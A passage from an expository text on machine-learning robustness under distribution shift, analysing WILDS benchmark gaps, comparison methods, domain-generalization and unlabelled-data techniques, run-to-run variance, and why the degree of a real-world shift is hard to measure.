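The table shows the scores Koh and colleagues measured in 2021 with ERM. They used networks that were standard then, such as ResNet-50 for photos and DistilBERT for text, so the scores don't show how current models perform.

| Dataset | Metric | Comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
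| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Average accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Accuracy averaged over sessions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
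| PovertyMap | Lower of urban and rural correlation | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | 10th-percentile accuracy | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

Every dataset shows a drop, but the sizes of the drops can't be used to rank the shifts by severity, because the metrics and comparisons differ. The choice of metric alone can change the size of a drop a lot. On iWildCam, the same models lost 16.0 points of macro F1, which weights all species equally, but only 4.1 points of average accuracy, from 75.7% to 71.6%.

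The 36.2-point gap on CivilComments is the largest in the table and one of the hardest to interpret. Comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train an accurate model on those comments alone, so Koh and colleagues could not run a test-to-test comparison for that group. They suggest that annotators may disagree more often about comments on some identities than on others. If so, part of the gap comes from noisy labels and would remain even if the training data had different proportions of each group.

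Chance variation in small samples explains 6.5 of the 18.1 points in the Amazon gap, since a model that was equally good for every reviewer would still score about 65.4% at the 10th percentile. The move to new reviewers seems to matter less than the differences between reviewers. The 10th percentile was 57.3% among reviewers who also appeared in the training set and 53.8% among new ones. Some people may also write reviews that reveal little about the rating they gave.

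In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) reran the WILDS baselines on iWildCam and FMoW and found that minor changes to the training settings raised the scores by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. They also found that validation scores on iWildCam were only weakly correlated with test scores, which makes it difficult to choose good settings. The gap between ID and OOD scores therefore depends on the training method as well as the shift, so anyone testing a new model has to measure both scores again.

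### When two comparisons disagree

On GlobalWheat, the size of the measured drop depends heavily on the comparison used. In the train-to-train comparison, the detector scored 77.1% on new photos from the European training sessions and 51.2% on the test sessions in Australia and North America, a gap of 25.9 points.

For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues split the photos from every test session in half at random. They put one half into the training set in place of the same number of European photos, and kept the other half for evaluation. On those remaining photos, the original detector scored 49.6% and the retrained one 63.3%. With these scores, the equation from the start of this section becomes

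$$\underbrace{77.1-49.6}_{27.5}=\underbrace{77.1-63.3}_{13.8\ \text{(difficulty)}}+\underbrace{63.3-49.6}_{13.7\ \text{(shift)}}.$$

About half of the apparent drop disappears when both detectors are evaluated on the same photos. This fraction is approximate because a detector trained only on the test sessions might have scored above 63.3%, which would mean the shift accounts for more of the drop.

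The balance differs from one field to another:

| Test session | Retrained detector | Original detector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3 | 77.1 | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas, May 2016 | 73.5 | 53.2 | 20.3 |
| Maricopa, Arizona, March 2020 | 34.7 | 16.0 | 18.7 |

The detector trained in Europe works almost as well in Saskatoon as one that has seen the site, so the shift does little harm there. The original detector does badly on the Kansas fields even though they are not especially hard, which suggests the shift is the cause. Maricopa is hard for both detectors, which Koh and colleagues attribute to the strong contrast in its photos and the wheat heads hidden under leaves. Local training data would improve the detector there, but it would still perform poorly.

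Koh and colleagues ran both comparisons on five of the datasets:

| Dataset | Train-to-train gap | Mixed-to-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| FMoW | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| RxRx1 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.12 | 0.15 |

On Camelyon17, moving only one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. More slides would probably have raised it further, so the 11.9-point gain is best read as a rough lower limit on the effect of the shift.

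On RxRx1, simple subtraction understates the effect of the shift because the unfamiliar test batches were easier than the training batches. Koh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mix of cell types. The rarest type, on which the model does worst, accounts for 3 of the 33 training batches and 1 of the 14 test batches. That difference of about two percentage points can't change average accuracy by more than about two points, but the two ID scores differ by 3.9. The test batches were probably easier in other ways too.

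In FMoW, the worst region also differs between the two scores, which complicates the comparison. On images from before 2013, the model was 69.1% accurate in Africa and 58.4% accurate in Europe. On images from 2016 and 2017, its accuracy in Africa fell to 32.3%, the lowest of any region. The train-to-train gap of 26.0 points therefore compares Africa in the later years with a different region in the earlier ones. Africa's own drop was larger, at 36.8 points. Training partly on later images raised accuracy to at least 48.6% in every region, so the shift accounts for at least 16.3 points of Africa's drop.

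*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduces a method that divides the change in a model's loss into three parts. The first comes from a larger share of examples that are hard but were common in training, such as dense fields. The second comes from a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, and the third from examples that were rare or absent in training. The method separates dense fields from unfamiliar ones, but an unfamiliar field may also be hard for any detector, so a comparison with a model trained on such fields is still needed.

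*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) adds confidence intervals and does not require detailed knowledge of which variables cause which. It can't yet analyse raw images or text, so a tester would first have to reduce them to a small set of features or recognizable concepts. Averages can also hide harm to subgroups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for sufficiently large subgroups that a shift harms disproportionately, and then for the changes responsible. This could be useful in a case like FMoW, where the average fell by only 6.7 points.

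### The datasets that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues also published results for shifts they considered and rejected. In several cases, standard training coped well:

| Data and task | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, recognizing which objects are in a driving photo | All hours to non-daytime only | Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.7% |
| BDD100K, same task | New York to California | Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 86.9% |
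| Amazon, predicting star ratings | Reviews up to 2013 to reviews from 2014–2018 | At most 1.1 points worse than a model trained on the later years |
| Yelp, predicting star ratings | Reviews up to 2013 to reviews from 2014–2019 | At most 3.1 points worse than a model trained on the later years |
| Yelp, same task | Familiar reviewers to new ones | 10th-percentile accuracy was 56.0% for both |

The BDD100K results depend on the task. Earlier studies had found that models were worse at outlining objects or drawing boxes around them in photos taken outside daylight hours. Tail lights are enough to tell that a photo contains a car, but not to locate the car's edges. The harm caused by a shift from day to night therefore varies with the model and the task.

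Results varied across the Amazon product categories. Apart from the large drop on clothing, accuracy on pet supplies was 2.0 points lower than for a model trained on that category, and most other categories showed a modest gap or none. Koh and colleagues caution that some of the comparison models had far less training data, which could have hidden a drop.

The New York police data showed a large disparity in model performance that the shift did not cause. The task was to predict which pedestrians stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Koh and colleagues, who say they oppose the stop-and-frisk policy, set the threshold so that the model found 60% of all weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who were armed. Precision was 36.2% for White pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. A model trained only on Black pedestrians did no better for them, at 13.1%.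 Similarly, a model trained only on the Bronx had a precision of 7.4% there, compared with 7.5% for a model trained on the whole city. In each comparison, the two models had the same amount of training data.

Black and Hispanic pedestrians accounted for more than 90% of the stops, so they were not a minority in the data. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. The police were also much more likely to stop unarmed Black people. Black people who were stopped were five times less likely to have a weapon than White people who were stopped, and precision tends to be lower when fewer people in a group are armed. The disparity matters for anyone who might use such a model, but a method designed for distribution shift would probably not remove it.

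ENCODE, the genomics candidate, did show large drops. The task was to predict where a protein binds to DNA in a cell type absent from training. For the protein MAX, average precision was 68.3 on cell types seen in training and 45.0 on liver, a gap of 23.3 points. But a model trained on liver reached only 57.6, so about 11 of those points reflected the difficulty of the liver data, which were of lower quality.

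For another protein, JUND, Koh and colleagues used each of six cell types as the test domain in turn. Models trained on several types averaged 54.1 on those types, while models trained on a single type averaged 62.4 on it. This difficulty in fitting all the cell types at once was one reason they ruled ENCODE out. The network may have been too limited, or the inputs may have lacked the information it needed. Training was also unstable.

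WILDS kept only shifts that hurt standard training, so its average gap overstates how much a typical candidate shift hurt the models of 2021. If $G$ is the drop that a shift causes and a benchmark keeps only shifts whose drop exceeds some threshold $t$, the average drop among those it keeps can't be smaller than the average among all the candidates:

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid G>t]\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}[G].$$

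WILDS had no fixed numerical threshold for the drop, but its selection of shifts has a similar effect to one. From the Amazon reviews, WILDS kept the shift between reviewers and rejected the shift between years. Random error adds to the problem, because a shift is more likely to be selected when its measured drop happens to be larger than its true drop.

The rejected datasets don't show that most real shifts are harmless, either. Koh and colleagues looked for shifts that would make a good benchmark rather than a representative sample of those that occur in practice. They also judged each shift by its effect on the models of the time, so a newer model may handle some of the shifts they kept or fail on one they rejected. To estimate how often shifts cause serious harm, researchers would have to choose the cases before measuring any drop, for example by following every hospital that adopts a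 particular classifier.

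## Comparing training methods and pre-trained models on WILDS

ERM ignores the domain labels that come with every WILDS dataset. Other training methods use them to look for patterns that hold at every hospital or camera, since these may also hold at new ones. Koh and colleagues tested three such methods in 2021, and only one dataset, CivilComments, clearly benefited. Data augmentation, unlabelled images and large pre-trained models have raised some scores by more, but researchers test them so differently that many of the scores are hard to compare.

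### Three methods that use domain labels

A classification network turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers called features, $\phi(x)$, and applies a linear classifier $w$ to them. Let $R_d$ be the model's average loss on training domain $d$.

CORAL (correlation alignment) adds a penalty when the features have a different distribution in different domains. If $\mu_d$ and $C_d$ are the mean and covariance of the features in domain $d$, the model minimizes, up to constant factors,

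$$\sum_d R_d+\lambda\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_{d'}\rVert_F^2\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one hospital's slides are pinker than the others and the network has a feature that responds to pink. The feature's mean is higher at that hospital, so the network can lower the penalty by dropping it. But the penalty ignores the labels. If impalas are common at one camera and rare at another, a feature that responds to impalas also has a different mean at each, and CORAL discourages it too.

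Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features that allow the same linear classifier to be the best one in every domain:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{v}R_d(v\circ\phi)\ \text{for every }d.$$

If grass in a photo is strong evidence of a cow at one camera and weak evidence at another, the best weight for grass differs between them, so grass fails the condition. The exact problem is hard to solve, so the usual version multiplies the outputs of the model $f$ by a number $s$ and penalizes any domain where changing $s$ from 1 would lower the loss:

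$$\sum_d R_d(f)+\lambda\sum_d\left(\frac{\partial R_d(s f)}{\partial s}\Big|_{s=1}\right)^2.$$

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss on the worst training domain:

$$\min_f\ \max_d\ R_d(f).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each domain and multiplies it by $e^{\eta R_d}$ at each step, so training puts increasing weight on the domains with the highest losses. Koh and colleagues used the default step size, $\eta=0.01$.

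The table shows their OOD scores, using the same metrics as before. CORAL and IRM were not run on GlobalWheat because neither adapts easily to drawing boxes.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
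| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM has the highest score on eight of the ten datasets. On CivilComments, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. All the groups in that dataset appear in training, so giving more weight to a neglected group directly improves the model on it. When the test data come from a new hospital, giving more weight to the hardest training hospital provides no information about the new one.

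Much of the gain on CivilComments may come from how the methods sample the data. All three sample equally from each domain, and Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to this sampling rather than to their penalties. For WILDS 2.0, Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM with balanced classes and reached 66.6% worst-group accuracy, closing about three-quarters of the gap between plain ERM and Group DRO.

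The comparison slightly favoured ERM, because Koh and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the penalty weight. On Camelyon17, the tuned weight for both CORAL and IRM was the smallest one tried, so weaker penalties might have done better still. IRM's very low score on iWildCam may be partly due to the usual estimate of its penalty, which Koh and colleagues suspect is too low when a domain has few examples.

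Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, offer a more general explanation for why methods like these gain so little. They consider features that must have the same distribution in every domain, given the label. When this requirement is met exactly, adding domains can't increase the information that the best such features carry about the label, and may reduce it. A feature that works at only half of the cameras must be discarded, even though it might have helped at a new camera similar to those. In their experiment with a fixed training budget, accuracy on the new domain first rose as they added training domains and then fell.

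Nguyen and colleagues propose a network with several components, each aligning only some of the domains. They tested it on DomainBed, an older collection of domain-generalization benchmarks with few domains each, so it is unknown how well the network would work on iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras. Their argument also conflicts with Koh and colleagues' hope that the large number of domains in WILDS would help future methods.

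### Choosing a model with ID or OOD validation data

Koh and colleagues compared ID and OOD validation data on six datasets, using ERM. Choosing the settings and stopping point on OOD data gave a higher OOD test score on three of them:

| Dataset | Chosen on ID data | Chosen on OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | 31.9 | 32.8 |

The choice made no difference on PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150. Each of the three gains is smaller than two standard errors, so they are modest evidence for OOD validation.

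Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite on DomainBed in 2020, with ID validation data leading to better OOD scores. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is because DomainBed's few domains differ so much. A model that does well on cartoons may not do well on photographs, whereas in WILDS one set of cameras is a reasonable stand-in for another. The two studies' procedures also differed in detail. Anyone comparing methods should therefore use the same kind of validation data for all of them.

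OOD validation can still mislead when it relies on a single domain. These are the average accuracies over ten runs on Camelyon17:

| Method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2 | 59.5 |
| IRM | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| ERM | 84.9 | 70.3 |

CORAL and IRM score highest at the validation hospital but lowest at the test hospital. The validation scores are so close that their order could be due to chance, but a researcher who relied on them would still have picked a method that does poorly at the test hospital.

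### How many runs a comparison needs

Training runs of the same method can give different results because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. On Camelyon17, the standard deviation of ERM's test accuracy across ten runs was 6.4 percentage points. The standard deviation was 3.6 points on CivilComments and below 2 points on every other dataset with a percentage score.

Suppose two methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs. After $n$ runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

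$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma=6.4$ and roughly normal variation, this gives:

| Runs per method | Standard error of the difference | Chance that one method leads by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 58% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 34% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 8% |
| 82 | 1.0 | Well under 0.1% |

So a study with three runs per method would report a lead of at least 5 points about a third of the time when there is no real difference. Even with the ten runs that WILDS requires for Camelyon17, a study can't reliably detect an improvement of two or three points.

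With only a few runs, a worse method can also rank above a better one. IRM averaged 6.1 points below ERM over ten runs. If the measured averages and standard deviations are correct, IRM would beat ERM in about 28% of comparisons with one run of each method and 15% of comparisons with three runs of each. Group DRO, which averaged 1.9 points below ERM, would beat it in 37% of the three-run comparisons.

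Testing more methods makes the problem worse. If a paper compares ERM with four new methods and all five are equally accurate, one of the new methods will come first 80% of the time. With three runs per method, the winner's average would be about 4 points above its true accuracy.

More runs reduce only the randomness of training, since the test set still contains a single hospital.

### Augmentation, architecture and pre-training

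Data augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by changing their colours or blanking out a patch. Sagawa and colleagues found that it raised ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0%. None of the three methods that use domain labels had improved on ERM there. The colour changes imitate the differences in staining between hospitals, which probably explains the large gain. On iWildCam and FMoW, augmentation added less than two points. A paper that combines a new method with augmentation and compares it with the 2021 baseline of 70.3% could credit the method with about 11 points that ERM would have gained from augmentation alone.

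Koh and colleagues therefore planned two leaderboard tracks for Camelyon17. In one, researchers had to train from scratch without techniques aimed at colour. The other allowed pre-trained networks and specialized methods for stain variation. Earlier work had already closed the gap with such methods on a variant of the dataset made from the same slides.

The standard model for iWildCam is a ResNet-50 that takes 448 by 448 pixel images and is pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Some researchers also use MegaDetector, a network that locates animals in camera-trap photos, or combine the predictions for all photos in a burst. Koh and colleagues expected both methods to raise scores. They left MegaDetector out of their baselines because its training data are not public, and they asked researchers to keep results that use it separate.

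Accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to which pre-trained network to use. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 networks on nine ecological tasks, including iWildCam, and found that ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variation in their average scores. DINOv2 and AIMv2 both reached 86.7% on ImageNet, but DINOv2 scored 30.5 on iWildCam and AIMv2 scored 20.5, even though DINOv2's input images were 224 pixels wide and AIMv2's were 448. The two networks also differ in size and pre-training method, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the gap.

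### What unlabelled data added

Sagawa and colleagues ran more than 600 experiments to test whether the unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0 would help. They used unlabelled examples from the test domains where WILDS 2.0 has them, the extra cameras for iWildCam, and the extra comments for CivilComments.

They tested three families of methods. One family, which includes CORAL and DANN, tries to make features from labelled and unlabelled data similar. DANN trains a second classifier to tell the two apart and penalizes features that let it succeed.

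Self-training methods treat the model's own predictions as labels. Pseudo-Label updates these predictions with every batch of examples. FixMatch does the same, but makes the prediction on a slightly altered image and trains the model to make the same prediction on a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" model to completion on the labelled data. The teacher then labels the unlabelled data to train a "student", which can become the next teacher.

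The remaining methods pre-train a network on unlabelled data before training it on labelled data. SwAV sorts images into clusters and trains the network to put different views of the same image in the same cluster. For text, masked language modelling hides some words and trains the network to fill them in.

The table gives OOD scores on four image datasets. All rows except the first use augmentation.

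| Method | Camelyon17 | FMoW | iWildCam | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 | 0.50 |
| ERM | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 0.49 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 0.36 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 31.9 | 0.33 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | 30.3 | – |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 | 0.30 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | 0.42 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 | 0.45 |
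| ERM with the true labels added | – | 58.7 | 44.0 | – |

Unlabelled data clearly helped only on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On Camelyon17, SwAV beat ERM by 9.4 points, almost four standard errors, and reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 points to 2.0. On GlobalWheat and OGB-MolPCBA, every method scored below ERM. On the two text datasets, the methods did about as well as ERM.

These failures probably don't come from programming errors. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same code on DomainNet, a standard test that trains models on photographs and tests them on sketches, and every method except CORAL beat ERM. FixMatch did very well there but fell 11 points below ERM on Camelyon17. Sagawa and colleagues suspect this is because FixMatch constantly updates its labels from the start of training, when many of them are wrong. Noisy Student generates labels only after the teacher model is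 fully trained.

The last row, for training with true labels on the extra data, shows how much information the methods failed to extract without those labels. On FMoW, the labels raised worst-region accuracy by 23.9 points over ERM, while Noisy Student gained 3.0 points without them, about an eighth as much. On iWildCam, labels for photos from thousands of extra cameras added 11.8 points, even though none of the photos came from the test cameras, and no method beat ERM without the labels.

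### Where scores stand in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2021, SwAV, which trained on unlabelled slides from the test hospital, had nearly closed the gap on Camelyon17. It scored 92.3% on the training hospitals and 91.4% on the test hospital. These scores somewhat understate the gap, because the SwAV model was chosen for its OOD performance. Plain ERM, chosen for ID performance, had reached 98.7% on the training hospitals.

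Pathology models that connect images with text can now do the task without training on any Camelyon17 labels. A model of this kind compares a patch with a written description of each class and picks the closest match, which researchers call zero-shot classification. MICS Lab added a zero-shot test to its THUNDER benchmark in October 2025. One of its datasets is labelled "wilds", which almost certainly means Camelyon17, the only WILDS dataset of tissue slides. The scores are F1 scores out of 100:

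| Model | Pre-training images | "wilds" | PatchCamelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Pathology | 89.4 | 71.4 |
| CONCH | Pathology | 83.2 | 57.8 |
| MUSK | Pathology | 71.2 | 53.5 |
| CLIP-L/14 | General | 70.2 | 55.6 |
| PLIP | Pathology | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| QuiltNet | Pathology | 44.3 | 65.8 |

KEEP's result is impressive for a model with no task-specific training, but it doesn't show that the gap has closed. The leaderboard lacks a matching score for the training hospitals and doesn't identify the split used, and some models may have been pre-trained on similar slides. Training on pathology images doesn't guarantee a high score, since PLIP and QuiltNet scored below the general-purpose CLIP. Results also change a lot on PatchCamelyon, another set of lymph-node patches. Kömen and colleagues found robustness deficits in pathology models, so a high score at one hospital is weak evidence of how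 well a model will do at others.

On FMoW, recent work with a standard network shows little progress in the worst region. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, trained a separate classifier for each of 11 source years. Their method, LADDER, compares the overall visual style of the unlabelled test images with that of each year. It then averages the classifiers from the five most similar years, giving more weight to closer matches. All methods used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and five runs:

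| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst region | Drop from ID validation to OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 30.7 | 9.1 |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| LADDER | 50.2 | 31.5 | 8.9 |

LADDER improved overall accuracy by 3.5 points, but the version that ignores style and weights every year equally improved it by 3.0. The 0.8-point difference in the worst region is smaller than its standard error. The drop from ID to OOD data hardly changed because LADDER improved performance on both. Noisy Student's 37.8% from 2021 is still well above these worst-region scores, though it trained on unlabelled images from the test years. Networks pre-trained on satellite images might do better, and testing them on the official split with the worst-region metric would show whether they narrow the gap.

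The iWildCam results are harder to interpret. Stevens kept each pre-trained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its features. The best macro F1 scores were 30.5 for DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and 29.3 for SigLIP 2, which learned from images and captions. A large CLIP model scored 23.2. A fully trained ResNet-50 scored 31.0 in 2021, but Stevens does not state which cameras were used for testing and notes that fixed features understate what fine-tuning can achieve. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether a fine-tuned CLIP or DINOv2 model has closed the gap. Finding out would require ID and OOD scores from the same model on the official cameras.

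Jiang and colleagues also tested LADDER on iWildCam, but trained on only 64 cameras and used a loss that gives rare species more weight. ERM's macro F1 was 11.2 in their tests, about a third of the official baseline, even though both used a ResNet-50. The best method depended on the metric:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| ARM-CML | 54.1 | 14.7 |
| LADDER | 61.7 | 11.6 |

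ARM-CML summarizes the unlabelled photos from a camera and uses the summary in each prediction. It did best on macro F1, which counts every species equally. LADDER got more photos right overall but was hardly better than ERM on macro F1.

Neither metric shows how badly a model does at its worst camera. Jiang and colleagues warn against using the worst camera's accuracy as a score, because some test cameras have very few photos. At a camera with five photos, one mistake changes the accuracy by 20 points. Cameras with few photos also tend to show only a few species, so a low score may reflect which species were photographed. Jiang and colleagues instead averaged accuracy over the 35 cameras with at least 50 photos, where LADDER scored 50.0% and ARM-CML 49.5%.

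The worst camera's score is unreliable even when cameras with few photos are left out. Suppose a model is 70% accurate at each of 35 cameras, and each camera has 50 independent photos. The standard error at each camera is about 6.5 points, so the lowest of the 35 accuracies would typically be around 56% by chance. Photos from the same burst are nearly identical, so the chance variation would be larger in practice.

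## Why the degree of a real-world shift is hard to set or measure

Each of these scores measures a model's performance only at the degree of shift its dataset happens to contain. To learn how accuracy changes as a shift grows, a tester needs to vary the shift's strength, or at least measure it, and both are hard to do with real data.

### Hospitals and cameras have no scale

Researchers can't adjust how much one hospital's slides differ from another's the way they can adjust the amount of blur in an image, and they can't tell from a hospital's name whether its slides differ a little or a lot from the training slides. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) write in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* that shifts in realistic datasets such as Camelyon17 and FMoW can be "subtle, hard to identify and impossible to control".

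Mixing data from two sources doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the test patches comes from Camelyon17's test hospital and the rest from the training hospitals. The expected accuracy of the 2021 model is

$$93.2\,(1-\alpha)+70.3\,\alpha,$$

a straight line between two scores the tester already has. Half and half gives about 81.8%. The mixture makes unfamiliar patches less common, but each one is as unfamiliar as before. A real intermediate degree would need a hospital whose slides look somewhat different from the training slides, but less so than those of the test hospital.

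Such hospitals probably exist, but Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, and three of them supply the training data. A tester could hold out each hospital in turn, but the training set would then change along with the test hospital, so the five results could not be compared on one scale. iWildCam has many cameras but no order to put them in. Sorting them by brightness, for example, would help only if brightness caused the errors.

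Tabular datasets have the same shortage. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will return to hospital or a borrower will repay a loan. In five of them, all the training data come from a single domain.

### Changes that come together

Natural shifts combine several changes. Hospitals that stain their slides differently, for example, may also treat patients of different ages or with more advanced disease. To study one factor alone, a tester needs sites that differ only in that factor. Three factors with two settings each give eight combinations, more than the five hospitals in Camelyon17.

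Sometimes the unwanted variation resembles the signal. In RxRx1, where the task is to recognize a genetic treatment from images of cells, a more concentrated growth medium can make cells multiply faster. Koh and colleagues point out that some genetic treatments do the same. Removing every visible effect of the growth medium might therefore also remove part of what the model has to recognize.

The effects of several changes also need not add up. The 2021 FMoW model, trained on satellite images from before 2013, had these accuracies in each region:

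| Region | Before 2013 | 2016–2017 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | 5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | 2.8 |

On the earlier images, Africa was one of the model's two best regions. In the other four regions, accuracy fell by an average of 5.7 points in the later years. If the effects of region and time added up, accuracy in Africa would have fallen to about 63%, not 32.3%. Koh and colleagues note that the large gap between regions appears only when time shifts as well, and suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions over the period. Lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because Oceania had the fewest training images and did best in the later years. A tester who studied region and time separately would have missed most of the drop in Africa.

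Gardner and colleagues argue that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) say that identifying the components of a shift from the data alone is also an open problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting in an environment.

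Correlated features can make the degree of a shift hard to set even when researchers create the shift themselves. *INCONVENIENT* (2026) tests how well language models generalize from convenience samples, which are data collected because they were easy to get. One of its severity settings multiplies a single coefficient by a chosen factor, and a factor closer to one makes a smaller change. On tasks that predict a number, moving a weakening factor closer to one did not consistently reduce the harm and sometimes increased it, probably because changing one coefficient also alters the influence of the other features.

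### One test set, different degrees of shift

The degree of a shift depends on the training data as much as on the test data. On Camelyon17, adding a single slide from the test hospital to the training set shrank the shift considerably. A tester therefore can't know how large a shift a test set represents without knowing the model's training data.

This is common with models trained on data from the web. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, was probably trained on sketches, paintings and clip art, so a benchmark that treats sketches as a new domain may not test it on anything new. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* that existing benchmarks may therefore overestimate the robustness of such models. They cite a 2024 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who retrained CLIP on cleaner data and found that its OOD performance fell.

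Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget the images in DomainNet, which include sketches and clip art. They trained it until its features for those images resembled its features for random noise, while also training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other knowledge. Its accuracy was then 45.5% on sketches and 53.0% on clip art, compared with 57.2% and 67.0% for a copy that received only the ordinary training. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 49.7% to 45.5%, so part of the damage was general. The experiment shows that CLIP can lose its ability to recognize sketches and clip art, but it doesn't measure how much earlier exposure to such images had helped, because training a model to represent sketches like noise is different from never showing it a sketch.

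The same doubt applies to WILDS. Its photos, reviews and code come from public collections, and a developer who trains a model on web data may have included some of them or very similar material. If the developer doesn't disclose the training data, a high score could mean either that the model handles the shift well or that there was hardly any shift.

### Measuring the distance between samples

A tester who can't set the degree of a shift might still be able to measure it. The usual approach is to calculate a distance between a sample of training inputs and a sample of test inputs, which requires no labels. Researchers mainly use domain classifiers, maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance, either on the inputs or on a model's features.

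A domain classifier is a model that learns to tell the two samples apart. If its error rate on held-out examples is $\varepsilon$, a common measure of distance is

$$2(1-2\varepsilon),$$

which is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it makes no errors. The measure assumes that how easily a classifier can separate two samples reflects how different they are. Once the separation is perfect, however, a larger shift can't raise the value any further. Since a classifier can often identify a slide's hospital from a pathology model's features with around 90% accuracy or more, many pairs of hospitals may be close to this ceiling. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) notes that domain classifiers also struggle at the other end of the scale, when two samples overlap heavily. They can mislead about the cause of a shift too. If two features are strongly correlated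 and only one of them moves, the best classifier uses both, because the unchanged feature helps it to predict what the other should have been.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages. A function called a kernel implicitly turns each input into a list of features, which may be infinitely long, and MMD is the distance between the average lists of the two samples:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2_{\mathcal H}.$$

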